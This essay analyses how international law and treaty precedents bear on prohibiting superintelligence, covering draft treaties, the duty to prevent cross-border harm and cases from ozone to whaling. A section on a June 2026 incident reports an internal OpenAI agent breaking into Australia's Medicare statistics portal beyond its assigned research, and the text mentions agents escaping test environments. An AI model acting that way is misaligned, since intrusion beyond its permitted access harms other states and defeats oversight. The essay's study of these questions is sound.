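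*Review* matters because the case for a prohibition rests on estimates that could be badly wrong. The draft provides for a conference every three years, open to all parties, and for tests of new models that would show whether the limits still make sense. But only the Executive Council can amend the agreement, and it may ignore what other parties recommend. If the United States wanted to relax the limits and China didn't, the limits would stay in place whatever the evidence showed.

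An *expiry* date would stop a temporary ban from becoming permanent through inertia, but the draft has unlimited duration. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, such as a safety field with years of successes behind it and a consensus that its methods work. They add that leaders might want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power first, which could take forever. The articles include none of these conditions. A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face force if it then tried to build superintelligence.

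Nobody can predict how long the safety problem will take to solve, and if a ban had a fixed end date, states might spend its last years preparing to race. These are reasons to avoid a fixed date, but a prohibition could meet both concerns by lapsing after, say, ten years unless a large majority of its members voted to renew it. The treaty could also state what evidence of safety would end it earlier. People waiting for a cure would then know what had to happen, and those who wanted more delay would have to argue for it in public.

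Finally, *no two powers should control the prohibition*. Two powers dominate a people that has to ask them for permission, even if they always grant it. The draft fails this condition. Scher and colleagues answer that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement can work without them, and that a small council can act quickly. They expect the council to admit other powerful states over time, but that wouldn't help Malawi.

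The training limits don't technically require control by two powers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits but a different governing structure. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected from the world's regions. No member has a veto, and most decisions need a simple majority. A conference in which every state has one vote elects the ten regional members and sets overall policy.

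The United States and China would hold two of those 15 seats, and both might well refuse to join on such terms because neither would trust a body it couldn't control to detect cheating by the other. But they need control mainly over verification. They could keep their own inspectors and intelligence services while the wider council decided what to prohibit, which exceptions to grant and when the prohibition should end.

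## Checking what international law requires of a state that endangers others

Neither of those draft treaties is in force, so a government that fears a superintelligence project abroad has to rely on older law, which courts and diplomats developed for smoke, mines, rivers and radioactive fallout. Under that law, a state must not cause serious harm across a border, and it should follow a certain procedure before it permits a dangerous activity.

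### How the duty developed

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the consequences were serious and the evidence of injury was clear and convincing. The tribunal awarded damages and limited the smelter's emissions. However, Canada had already agreed by treaty to arbitrate and to pay for proven damage, and the tribunal relied heavily on US cases about pollution between US states. The award is therefore weaker evidence of what states owed each other without a treaty than its fame suggests. The International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers that the UN General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law, still cites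 the award as an early source of a principle the Commission considers well established.

The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case that states have a related duty not to knowingly let anyone use their territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the Court held, by 11 votes to 5, that Albania must have known about them, since nobody could have laid them so close to its coast unnoticed, and that it should have warned the ships. The judgment bound Albania, but Albania did not pay compensation until the 1990s.

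In 1996 the Court gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Such opinions are not binding, though governments and other courts take them seriously. The judges stated that international law obliges states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states, but they did not find that this obligation outlawed nuclear weapons. They held that using the weapons would generally violate the law of war, but could not say whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this holding, and the president's casting vote decided it. A government that claimed it had to build superintelligence before an enemy did would probably cite this passage, although a training run in peacetime is not self-defence in any ordinary sense.

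The Court gave its fullest statement of the duty on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change. UNRIC's *Climate* reports that the judges agreed unanimously that states must prevent significant damage to the environment and cooperate in good faith. The Court rejected some governments' argument that the old duty did not fit a global problem with many contributors, and Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that the customary duty applies alongside the climate treaties. The duty arises once there is a risk of significant harm, so states may not wait for the damage. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, states also owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so a country can complain without showing that it has suffered a special injury.

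This opinion is not binding either, as Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) points out, but it makes the duty hard to deny in environmental cases. It helps a state that objects to superintelligence by showing that the duty can cover a worldwide danger. But the Court wrote only about the environment, so its words would easily cover a machine that poisoned the oceans but would be harder to apply to one that took control of every government without damaging the environment.

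### The steps before a dangerous project

The best guide to the procedure is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Pemmaraju, the special rapporteur who guided the work, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly "took note" of the text. Governments have not turned the nineteen articles into a treaty, so the articles bind states only where they restate customary law. The core of the procedure probably does restate it, because the Court held in later cases that a state must assess a serious cross-border risk and, if the assessment confirms it, notify and consult the states in danger. The finer details, such as deadlines, are less likely to reflect customary law.

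The articles cover activities that international law does not otherwise prohibit but that could cause significant harm abroad through their "physical consequences". A superintelligence that released a virus would have such consequences, but one that only put foreign accountants out of work would not, because the International Law Commission meant to exclude the effects of economic policy. A low probability of disastrous harm counts as a risk, so a training run with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would qualify. The articles never mention AI, but that does not exclude it. The Commission decided against listing dangerous activities, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date.

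If an American company planned a training run that it thought could produce superintelligence, the articles would first require the United States to make the company get authorisation. This would require a law, and recent attempts at far milder rules have failed. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden recount in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI standards and that California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Without some duty to report, the government might not know about the run.

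The government would then have to base its decision on a *risk assessment* that covers people, property and the environment abroad. Engineers can calculate what would happen if a dam burst, but informed estimates of the chance of catastrophe from a first superintelligence range from under 1 per cent to near certainty, and the articles contain no rule for deciding whose estimate to use.

If the assessment found a serious risk, the United States would have to *notify* the states likely to suffer harm, which here means more than 190 governments. It would also have to send them the technical information behind the assessment and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. A state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, and much of the evidence about a frontier model could qualify on both grounds. A country with no AI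 specialists might therefore receive a summary with few details and be unable to check it.

Any notified state could ask for consultation on measures to prevent the harm or reduce the risk. The talks would therefore start with how to run the project safely, and would consider whether to run it at all only if no such measures exist.

In those talks the states must look for a fair *balance of interests*. They weigh the degree of risk and the means of reducing it against the project's importance, including its social and economic benefits. They also consider who will pay for prevention, whether another activity could replace the project, and what standards the objecting state applies at home. The builders would point to new cures. An objector such as China could answer that narrow medical AI might find many of them, but this argument would be less persuasive if China permitted similar runs itself.

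Some governments worried that this weighing would weaken the duty to take care. According to a report in the International Law Commission's records, Pemmaraju answered that the balance only defined the duty in a mutually acceptable way and did not weaken it. That is reassuring in principle, but the builder's government makes the final assessment in its own case.

If the United States notified nobody, a state with reasonable grounds to fear harm could demand the same information and talks. It could also ask for precautions during the talks and, where appropriate, a suspension of the project for a reasonable period, which is the closest the articles come to providing for a pause.

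If the other state still objects after consultation, the United States may authorise the run anyway, but it must take the objector's interests into account and keep the risk under review. If the dispute is still unresolved after six months, either side can require an impartial fact-finding commission, whose report both must consider in good faith but need not follow.

### Why an objection is not a veto

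The commission said explicitly that states in danger have a right to help manage the risk but no right to veto the project. An arbitral tribunal had taken much the same position in the 1957 Lac Lanoux case. France wanted to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees to make electricity, then return an equal amount to the river before it reached Spanish farms. Spain argued that France needed its agreement. The tribunal held that such a requirement would let one state paralyse another's power over its own territory. It found that France had to consult Spain in good faith and seriously consider its interests, and that France had done both.

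Lac Lanoux gives only limited support to a builder whose project might kill everyone. Spain would have got its water back, and it had not clearly claimed that the works carried an abnormal risk. The tribunal therefore had no reason to decide whether France could have gone ahead over Spain's objection if the scheme had threatened catastrophic flooding in Spain.

A state that skips the procedure may also face few consequences. Uruguay authorised a pulp mill on a river it shares with Argentina without first properly notifying Argentina. In 2010 the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties under a treaty between them, but did not find that the mill had polluted the river unlawfully. It treated the finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open. The commission also says that failing to prevent or minimise a risk does not imply that the activity is prohibited.

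Still, a state without a veto may have a good legal case. The duty of prevention depends on how dangerous a project is and what precautions are available, whereas a veto would let the state stop a project for any reason. The commission expects more care as the danger grows. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an objecting state can argue that the only adequate precaution is for the state hosting the project to refuse permission. The objecting state's own refusal to consent would then be only evidence that other people take the danger seriously. The argument is plausible but untested, since no international court appears to have ruled a peaceful project unlawful on this ground alone.

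All these rights belong to states. The Kurds and the Sámi would receive notification only through governments that might disagree with them. Under the articles, states should also inform the public likely to suffer harm and find out its views, which gives a people without a state a chance to speak. But that people would not have the equal seat in the talks that it would have under Young's account of self-determination.

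This body of law gives even less support to a people that objects to a prohibition. A country that closes its own laboratories causes no physical harm across a border, even if patients abroad lose a cure. The promised benefits count only as one factor to be weighed when another state challenges the project. This fits the view that endangering people is worse than withholding help from them, though the law's drafters had in mind factories and dams, not a technology that might both endanger and help people on a global scale.

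### France's nuclear tests in the Pacific

France's nuclear tests are the closest precedent for one state imposing a grave hazard on others over their protests. From 1966 France exploded bombs above two atolls in French Polynesia, and the wind carried fallout across the Pacific. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice.

Australia argued that the fallout could make people sick. It also claimed the right to decide for itself whether its people would be exposed to artificial radiation, which is close to claiming that imposing a risk without consent is wrong in itself. France maintained that the fallout was too slight to hurt anyone, denied that the Court had jurisdiction, and refused to appear.

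On 22 June 1973 the Court ordered interim measures by eight votes to six, requiring France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia or New Zealand while the cases continued. The judges acted because the evidence did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage. They did not find that fallout had harmed anyone. For a state that fears superintelligence, this is the most encouraging part of the cases, because the Court ordered a stop before anybody had proved harm.

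France tested again within weeks. New Zealand sent a frigate to the edge of the test zone with a cabinet minister on board, but France kept testing that year and the next. Lawyers disagreed at the time about whether interim measures were binding, and the Court did not rule that they were until 2001. In January 1974 France withdrew its general consent to be sued before the Court.

In 1974 the French president and ministers announced that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. In December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France and that the dispute had therefore disappeared. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked for a ruling on whether atmospheric testing was lawful. The majority thought Australia's real aim had been to end the tests, so the Court never decided whether a state may expose others to fallout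 without their agreement.

France moved its tests underground. When it resumed them in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the Court refused by twelve votes to three because the original case had concerned only atmospheric tests. France exploded six more bombs and then ended its testing permanently.

Protest, publicity and litigation together probably helped to end the atmospheric tests, but France could also test underground and still get most of what it wanted. Builders of superintelligence have no obvious equivalent of an underground test, since AI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026. The Pacific governments also had years to object between one explosion and the next, whereas a first superintelligence might leave no later chance to object.

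French Polynesians had the most at stake, but they were not a party to the case. Only states can bring disputes to the Court, and France represented them as their state.

A lawsuit over superintelligence might not even reach the interim measures stage. The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented, either in advance or for that particular case. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. An objecting state would need a treaty in which the state building the superintelligence had accepted the Court's jurisdiction over such disputes. Otherwise, it could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion. Small island states did this on climate change, and the opinion came more than two years after the request.

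### An American agent in an Australian portal

A minor incident in June 2026 shows how these duties work when the danger comes from a company's software. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents the Australian government released in November. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

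OpenAI searched billions of past agent runs and had documented the intrusion by 12 August. It emailed Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, which was 83 days after the intrusion. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where officials noticed it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard eight days after that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman.

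Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

Australia would struggle to bring a claim against the United States over this. The theft of a list of files probably doesn't count as significant harm through physical consequences. The Corfu Channel rule covers what a state knowingly allows, so it doesn't apply either if Washington did not know about the agent. The 2001 articles require the state of origin to warn others of an emergency without delay, but no company has to warn the government, so it may have no warning to pass on. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that notifying was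 at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Albanese announced on 10 November that his government had accepted a review's recommendations, which include mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the review only asks officials to consider such rules and creates no duty yet. Even a good Australian law would mainly bring a faster warning after an agent had crossed the border. Notification before the harm matters far more with superintelligence, but it depends on the developer knowing what its system is about to do, and in June OpenAI was unaware even of actions its agent had already taken.

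### Whether the duty extends to AI

Druzin and colleagues make the most ambitious case that international law already requires states to regulate AI's risk to human survival. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes from environmental law, but they also find it in treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. They combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

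The first step is open to serious doubt. The paper's footnotes cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who confines the principle to the environment, and a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 considered its general status unsettled. The second step is doubtful for a different reason. The United States has long denied that its main human rights treaty protects people outside American territory, which would exclude a farmer in Senegal.

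Even if both steps hold, they establish a duty to regulate but not a duty to prohibit. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including inaction. Because people also die during a delay, the principle does not settle how long a state should make a developer wait.

Other writers rely on the more modest duty of due diligence, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts but not to guarantee a result. Coco and Dias's *'Handle with Care'* (2023) examines how this duty applies to a state's use of AI. In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby uses this duty and the duty to prevent cross-border harm to argue that governments should prepare a joint emergency plan for an escaped superintelligence. Relying on due diligence requires fewer new legal premises than the argument from precaution, but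 it leaves each government more room to say that it has done enough.

International law binds states, but it can still apply when private companies build AI. A private company owned the Trail smelter, and the 2025 climate opinion accepts that a state can break its duty by failing to regulate private polluters. It is harder to identify the responsible state when a company in California trains a model in data centres on three continents. The International Law Commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place and expects states with overlapping authority to act jointly where appropriate. Without joint action, an American company could move its training to a country that does not assess the risks, though that country would then owe the same duties to everyone else.

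Causation is a better objection, at least after an accident. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes between whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct and whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. AI makes both tests hard to meet. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that opaque systems with many developers undermine the law's assumption that causes can be traced, and that victims bear the loss because they cannot get the evidence. Before a launch, however, an objector needs to show only a credible route to harm. If the law required clear and convincing proof of injury, as the Trail tribunal did for damage that had already happened, nobody could invoke the duty against a first superintelligence.

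No agreed threshold separates a risk that states must prevent from one they may ignore. The commission's test is what a properly informed observer would think possible. That test works for a nuclear reactor, but Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are both properly informed and strongly disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could choose experts who think the risk is low. States could make this harder by agreeing in advance on who does the assessment and what result would stop a training run, but that would require a treaty, and they don't have one.

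The timing of remedies is also a problem. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell on northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. Tran looks to similar arrangements for AI, including compensation funds that spread the cost of an accident and liability that doesn't depend on fault. These could help Australia after a worse intrusion than the one in June. They would be useless after extinction, so a state that objects to superintelligence needs a remedy before the launch. Under existing law, it can mostly get only information, talks and possibly an advisory opinion that arrives too late.

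## Comparing earlier global decisions that bound states against their will

A treaty could give objecting states a remedy before a launch, but it binds only the states that agree to it. Under this rule of state consent, a prohibition on superintelligence that the United States refused to sign would not apply to American laboratories, even if every other state had signed. Governments have sometimes worked around the rule, and their decisions on ozone, whales and weapons show which impositions states have tolerated and what they demanded in return. These decisions don't prove that governments had the right to impose them, since states may come to tolerate a decision that is unjust.

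### The case against requiring consent

Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, describes two weaknesses of treaties. States can stay out of a treaty even when it cannot work without them, which he calls a participation deficit. Because there is no world police force, states that join can break their promises, which he calls a compliance deficit. Binding states without their consent reduces the participation deficit but may increase the compliance deficit, since a government that never accepted a rule has less reason to keep it.

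*Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) explains how requiring every state's consent can block a treaty that would benefit states overall. Suppose nine states would each gain 10 from a treaty and a tenth would lose 20. The ten together would be 70 better off, but the tenth can refuse. Economists call such a treaty a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. A consent rule allows only Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off. In principle the nine could pay the tenth to agree, but Guzman thinks such bargains are often too difficult to arrange, especially when many states take part. Twenty-three states negotiated the first general trade agreement after the Second World War. By 2012 its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 153 members, and talks that had begun in 2001 showed no sign of ending.

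Guzman considers three reasons for keeping the consent rule. States may be more likely to obey rules they accepted, but they often break those too, and a rule that many break, such as the ban on war crimes, can still do good. Consent may make rules legitimate, but hardly anyone thinks a national parliament should need unanimity. Consent blocks harmful rules, but it also blocks many that would help most states a great deal. As a modest remedy, he wants governments to give more weight to the non-binding norms of international organisations and tribunals.

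This argument can support either decision on superintelligence. In the earlier example of two peoples, building it raised the total expected years of life but reduced those of the longer-lived people. If larger total gains justify overriding a refusal, they would justify imposing superintelligence on that people. Anyone who uses the argument against states that reject a ban also has to accept it when building gives the larger total.

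The consent rule makes it easier to build superintelligence than to prohibit it, because a prohibition needs a treaty, which one refusal can defeat, and building needs none. Apart from the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, a state may generally do whatever it has not agreed to stop doing. Tuvalu, for example, can reject any climate treaty, but this does not protect it from rising seas.

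### What consent protects

The best reason to keep the rule that states must consent is that weak states have little else to protect them. If a majority or a council could bind states that had not agreed, powerful governments would probably write most of the rules and exempt themselves from inconvenient ones. Malawi cannot threaten anyone with sanctions, but its government can decline to sign, and states that need its signature must then offer it something. This protects Malawi's people only if their government acts for them. Van Rooyen argues in a doctoral thesis that a state's consent cannot make international law legitimate unless the individuals in that state have authorised it.

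Powerful states can also get weaker states to consent while giving them little choice. When governments created the World Trade Organization, poorer countries accepted stricter patent rules that most of them did not want. On one reading, as Guzman notes, they traded these for better access to rich markets. On a less hopeful reading, rich countries replaced the old trading system with a new one, so poorer countries could no longer keep their existing terms and had to accept the patent rules or lose their place in world trade.

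Powerful states can also impose rules on others without a treaty. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, partly sympathizes with the case against requiring consent but finds it one-sided because it neglects who ought to decide. He examines competition law, where governments never agreed on a world treaty. American and European authorities instead applied their own laws to foreign companies whose conduct affected their markets. Similarly, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 without a treaty. Small states could therefore keep their right to refuse a treaty on superintelligence and still live under terms that the United States and China had agreed between themselves.

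Besson (2023), in *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law*, holds that consent contributes to the legitimacy of international law but does not explain why states must obey that law. In her view, which is close to Raz's account of authority, they must obey when the law gives them good reasons to act. On this view, a state's refusal counts against a ban but is not decisive.

van Rooyen suggests that consent may be necessary for one part of international law, the law of cooperation, as distinct from the law of coexistence. Coexistence covers the minimum that lets states live side by side, such as respect for borders, and cooperation covers projects they take on together. He also suggests an international harm principle to protect third parties. A rule against endangering everyone else's survival looks like coexistence, so a state might not be entitled to refuse it. Sharing computing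 power or paying for foreign hospitals looks like cooperation. The trouble is that a workable prohibition also needs inspectors and limits on research, which states have usually accepted only by agreement.

### Ozone and the vote that nobody needed

The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage it. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed on an unusual procedure for tightening the limits. Members must first seek consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt a stricter limit that binds every member, including those that voted against it. Since 1990 that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrialised ones. The procedure covers only chemicals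 the treaty already controls. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They made both decisions by consensus. Helfer reports that by the mid-2000s they had never used the protocol's majority vote, which can bind states that object, so no state had been outvoted. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a reluctant government that knows it can lose has a reason to compromise.

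The Protocol's trade rules put more pressure on outsiders. Members may not buy the controlled chemicals from non-members or sell to them, although a non-member that meets the limits can be exempted. Because every state benefits from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it joins, each could leave the effort to others if the Protocol did not also make this trade depend on joining or meeting the limits.

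India and China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They objected that rich countries had used most of the CFCs and now wanted poorer ones to pay for expensive replacements. The original agreement already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members added a fund to pay their costs, with more money promised if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The right to refuse worked as its defenders say it should, because two poorer countries used it to get better terms.

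By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Industry deserves some of the credit. Helfer notes that the companies that made most of the chemicals developed affordable substitutes, which left governments with much less to disagree about.

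### Whaling and the right to object

Members of the International Whaling Commission, which dates from 1946, can change its hunting rules by a three-quarters majority. A government that objects to a change within a set period is not bound by it. In July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. Many of the states that voted for the ban had no whaling industry to give up.

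Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway kept its objection, so it has been able to hunt minke whales commercially since 1993 without breaking the rules. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters. The right to object was therefore less useful to a government that depended on another state's goodwill. Japan then continued to hunt under an exception for scientific research, but in 2014 the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to four, that its Antarctic programme did not qualify for that exception.

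The International Whaling Commission had promised to reassess its ban on commercial whaling by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious formula for setting catch limits, and in 1993 the chairman of their committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because the commission would not adopt it. The commission accepted the formula a year later but has never used it. Lifting the ban takes the same three-quarters majority that imposed it, so just over a quarter of the members can keep it in place. Japan's last attempt to resume commercial whaling under the commission failed by 41 votes to 27 in 2018. Japan left the following year and now hunts whales in its own waters, but it stopped hunting them in the Antarctic.

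An earlier dispute involved Indigenous peoples rather than a state. In 1977 the International Whaling Commission banned the hunting of bowhead whales, on which Iñupiat and Yupik communities in Alaska relied for food, because its scientists believed that very few were left. The whalers said that nobody had consulted them and that the scientists were missing whales that travelled under the ice. The United States held the seat on the commission, so it had to negotiate for them. Within months, the whalers received a small quota. They also formed their own commission and helped pay for better counts, and they turned out to be right about the missing whales. The quota grew as the counts improved.

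The moratorium on commercial whaling worked well compared with unlimited hunting. Several whale populations have grown strongly, even though a few countries never stopped whaling. The whales survived Norway's exemption, but a single exemption could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

### Resolution 1540 and the states that had no vote

The UN Security Council can make decisions that every member of the UN must carry out. It had mostly used this power in particular conflicts, but in 2001 it began to write general rules. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, it made the core of a treaty on terrorist financing binding on every member, though only four states had ratified the treaty. Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other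 private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to secure dangerous materials and control their export.

In 2004, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, including Pakistan, which had questioned whether the Council had any right to legislate for the world. India had no seat, and told the Council that it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its own parliament. In 2005, however, India passed a law with many of the same requirements.

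A defender of the resolution can answer India that every state agreed to obey the Council when it joined the UN. Helfer finds this kind of answer too easy, because joining an organisation does not mean accepting whatever it later decides. He cites the jurist Christian Tomuschat, who calls advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". The answer is somewhat stronger here, since the Charter explicitly makes the Council's decisions binding. But few of the governments that joined could have expected the Council to pass general laws, and leaving the UN is hardly a practical alternative.

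Helfer also explains why a rule of this kind can work without consent. In an assurance game, each state wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. Fighting terrorism is often like this, because a country with good border controls is still in danger if its neighbour has none. A common rule gives each state confidence that its effort won't be wasted. Protecting the environment is more often a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does best if the others make the sacrifice and it does not.

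States can disagree about which of these games they are playing with superintelligence. A government that thinks the first such system would probably kill everyone doesn't want to build one, even if none of its rivals do. For that government, a ban is an assurance game. A government that thinks the danger is small would most like to be the only builder, even under a ban. Evidence about the danger could therefore do more to make a ban work than a clever voting rule. The public position of the United States in late 2026 suggests that its government is of the second kind.

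Resolution 1540 did not restrict the weapons of the five permanent members, each of which could have vetoed it, though their arsenals are much larger than anything a terrorist could build. Of these cases, only Resolution 1540 bound every state without asking each one, and it required something that nearly all of them already wanted.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states outside it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bound only the states that chose to join it. It lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any. In return, those members may use nuclear power for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, but the vote did not oblige any state to join. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania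 and Zambia voted against it, and India abstained.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested a device in 1974 and weapons in 1998, and Pakistan tested its own within weeks. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but almost everyone believes it does. A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

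Indian governments objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal. They held that a rule dividing the world into permanent nuclear haves and have-nots could not morally bind India, and the politician Jaswant Singh called the result "nuclear apartheid". In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, although the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes had not disarmed. Non-nuclear states thereby gave up the chance to make a later renewal depend on progress toward disarmament.

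Even so, nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. It is hard to know how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed, because American protection and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged many governments. Four new nuclear states in half a century might count as success for a treaty on bombs, since a bomb does damage only if someone uses it, but even one such failure of a treaty on superintelligence could end humanity.

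### Solar geoengineering, where both sides fear the decision

Solar geoengineering, the Texan billionaire's scheme in *Termination Shock*, is a real proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with sulphur particles sprayed high in the atmosphere. It would cost an estimated few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. It would probably lower temperatures, since the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released similar particles and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. The effects of geoengineering on rainfall are much less certain.

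Those effects could vary widely from place to place. *Asymmetric Forcing from Stratospheric Aerosols Impacts Sahelian Rainfall* (2013), by Jim Haywood and colleagues, simulated spraying in one hemisphere at a time. In the simulations, spraying particles over the north caused drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, while spraying over the south increased rainfall there. A farmer in northern Senegal could lose his crop or have a better one, depending on where other people chose to spray.

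In *Solar Geoengineering: The Case for an International Non-Use Agreement* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues asked governments to rule out solar geoengineering. States that joined the agreement would not deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents on it, and they would oppose its adoption as a policy in international bodies. Biermann and colleagues argue that nobody should deploy it, partly because no existing institution could control deployment fairly. In their view, poorer countries have too little power in all of these institutions. A supporter of prohibiting superintelligence could make the same argument against building it.

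Some researchers from poorer countries fear being left out of the science. Atiq Rahman, Paulo Artaxo, Asfawossen Asrat and Andy Parker argued in *Developing Countries Must Lead on Solar Geoengineering Research* (2018) that the countries most exposed to climate change have the most to gain or lose. They did not endorse using the technology, but their argument counts against the later proposal, because ending public funding would most hurt scientists in places like Dhaka or Addis Ababa, who have few other sources of money. Poorer countries also tend to be hotter, so they may need the cooling more.

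On climate intervention, as on AI, a government's vote is an unreliable guide to its people's view. For *Public Perceptions and Support of Climate Intervention Technologies Across the Global North and Global South*, Chad Baum and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries and found that those in the global South were generally more favourable to such technologies. Yet in 2023 African environment ministers called for a global mechanism to ensure that nobody uses solar geoengineering.

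At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in February 2024, Switzerland proposed that experts gather information on solar geoengineering. Many African states, with Colombia and Mexico, wanted the text to point towards non-use, while the United States and Saudi Arabia resisted new restrictions. The delegates could not agree even on how to study the subject, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal. African ministers repeated their demand in 2025, but the Assembly passed no resolution on it that December. In October 2025 a private company, Stardust, had announced that it had raised 60 million dollars to develop reflective particles. If a global decision requires the consent of every state, a deadlock leaves the decision to whoever is ready to act first.

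### How a decision on superintelligence compares

| Case | Proof of harm | Substitutes | Way out for objectors | Burdens | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Strong, but incomplete in 1987 | Affordable | Stay out or leave, and lose trade | Lighter for poorer countries | Easy and frequent |
| Whaling | Strong for some species only | Other foods and oils | Object or leave | On a few whaling states | Needs three-quarters of votes |
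| Resolution 1540 | A known smuggling network | Hardly needed | None | Great powers' arsenals exempt | By the Council, subject to veto |
| Nuclear weapons | Beyond doubt after 1945 | Civil nuclear power, allies' protection | Stay out or leave | Unequal by design | Very hard |
| Solar geoengineering | Models and volcanoes | Cutting emissions, but slower | Not settled | Not settled | Abrupt end to spraying is dangerous |

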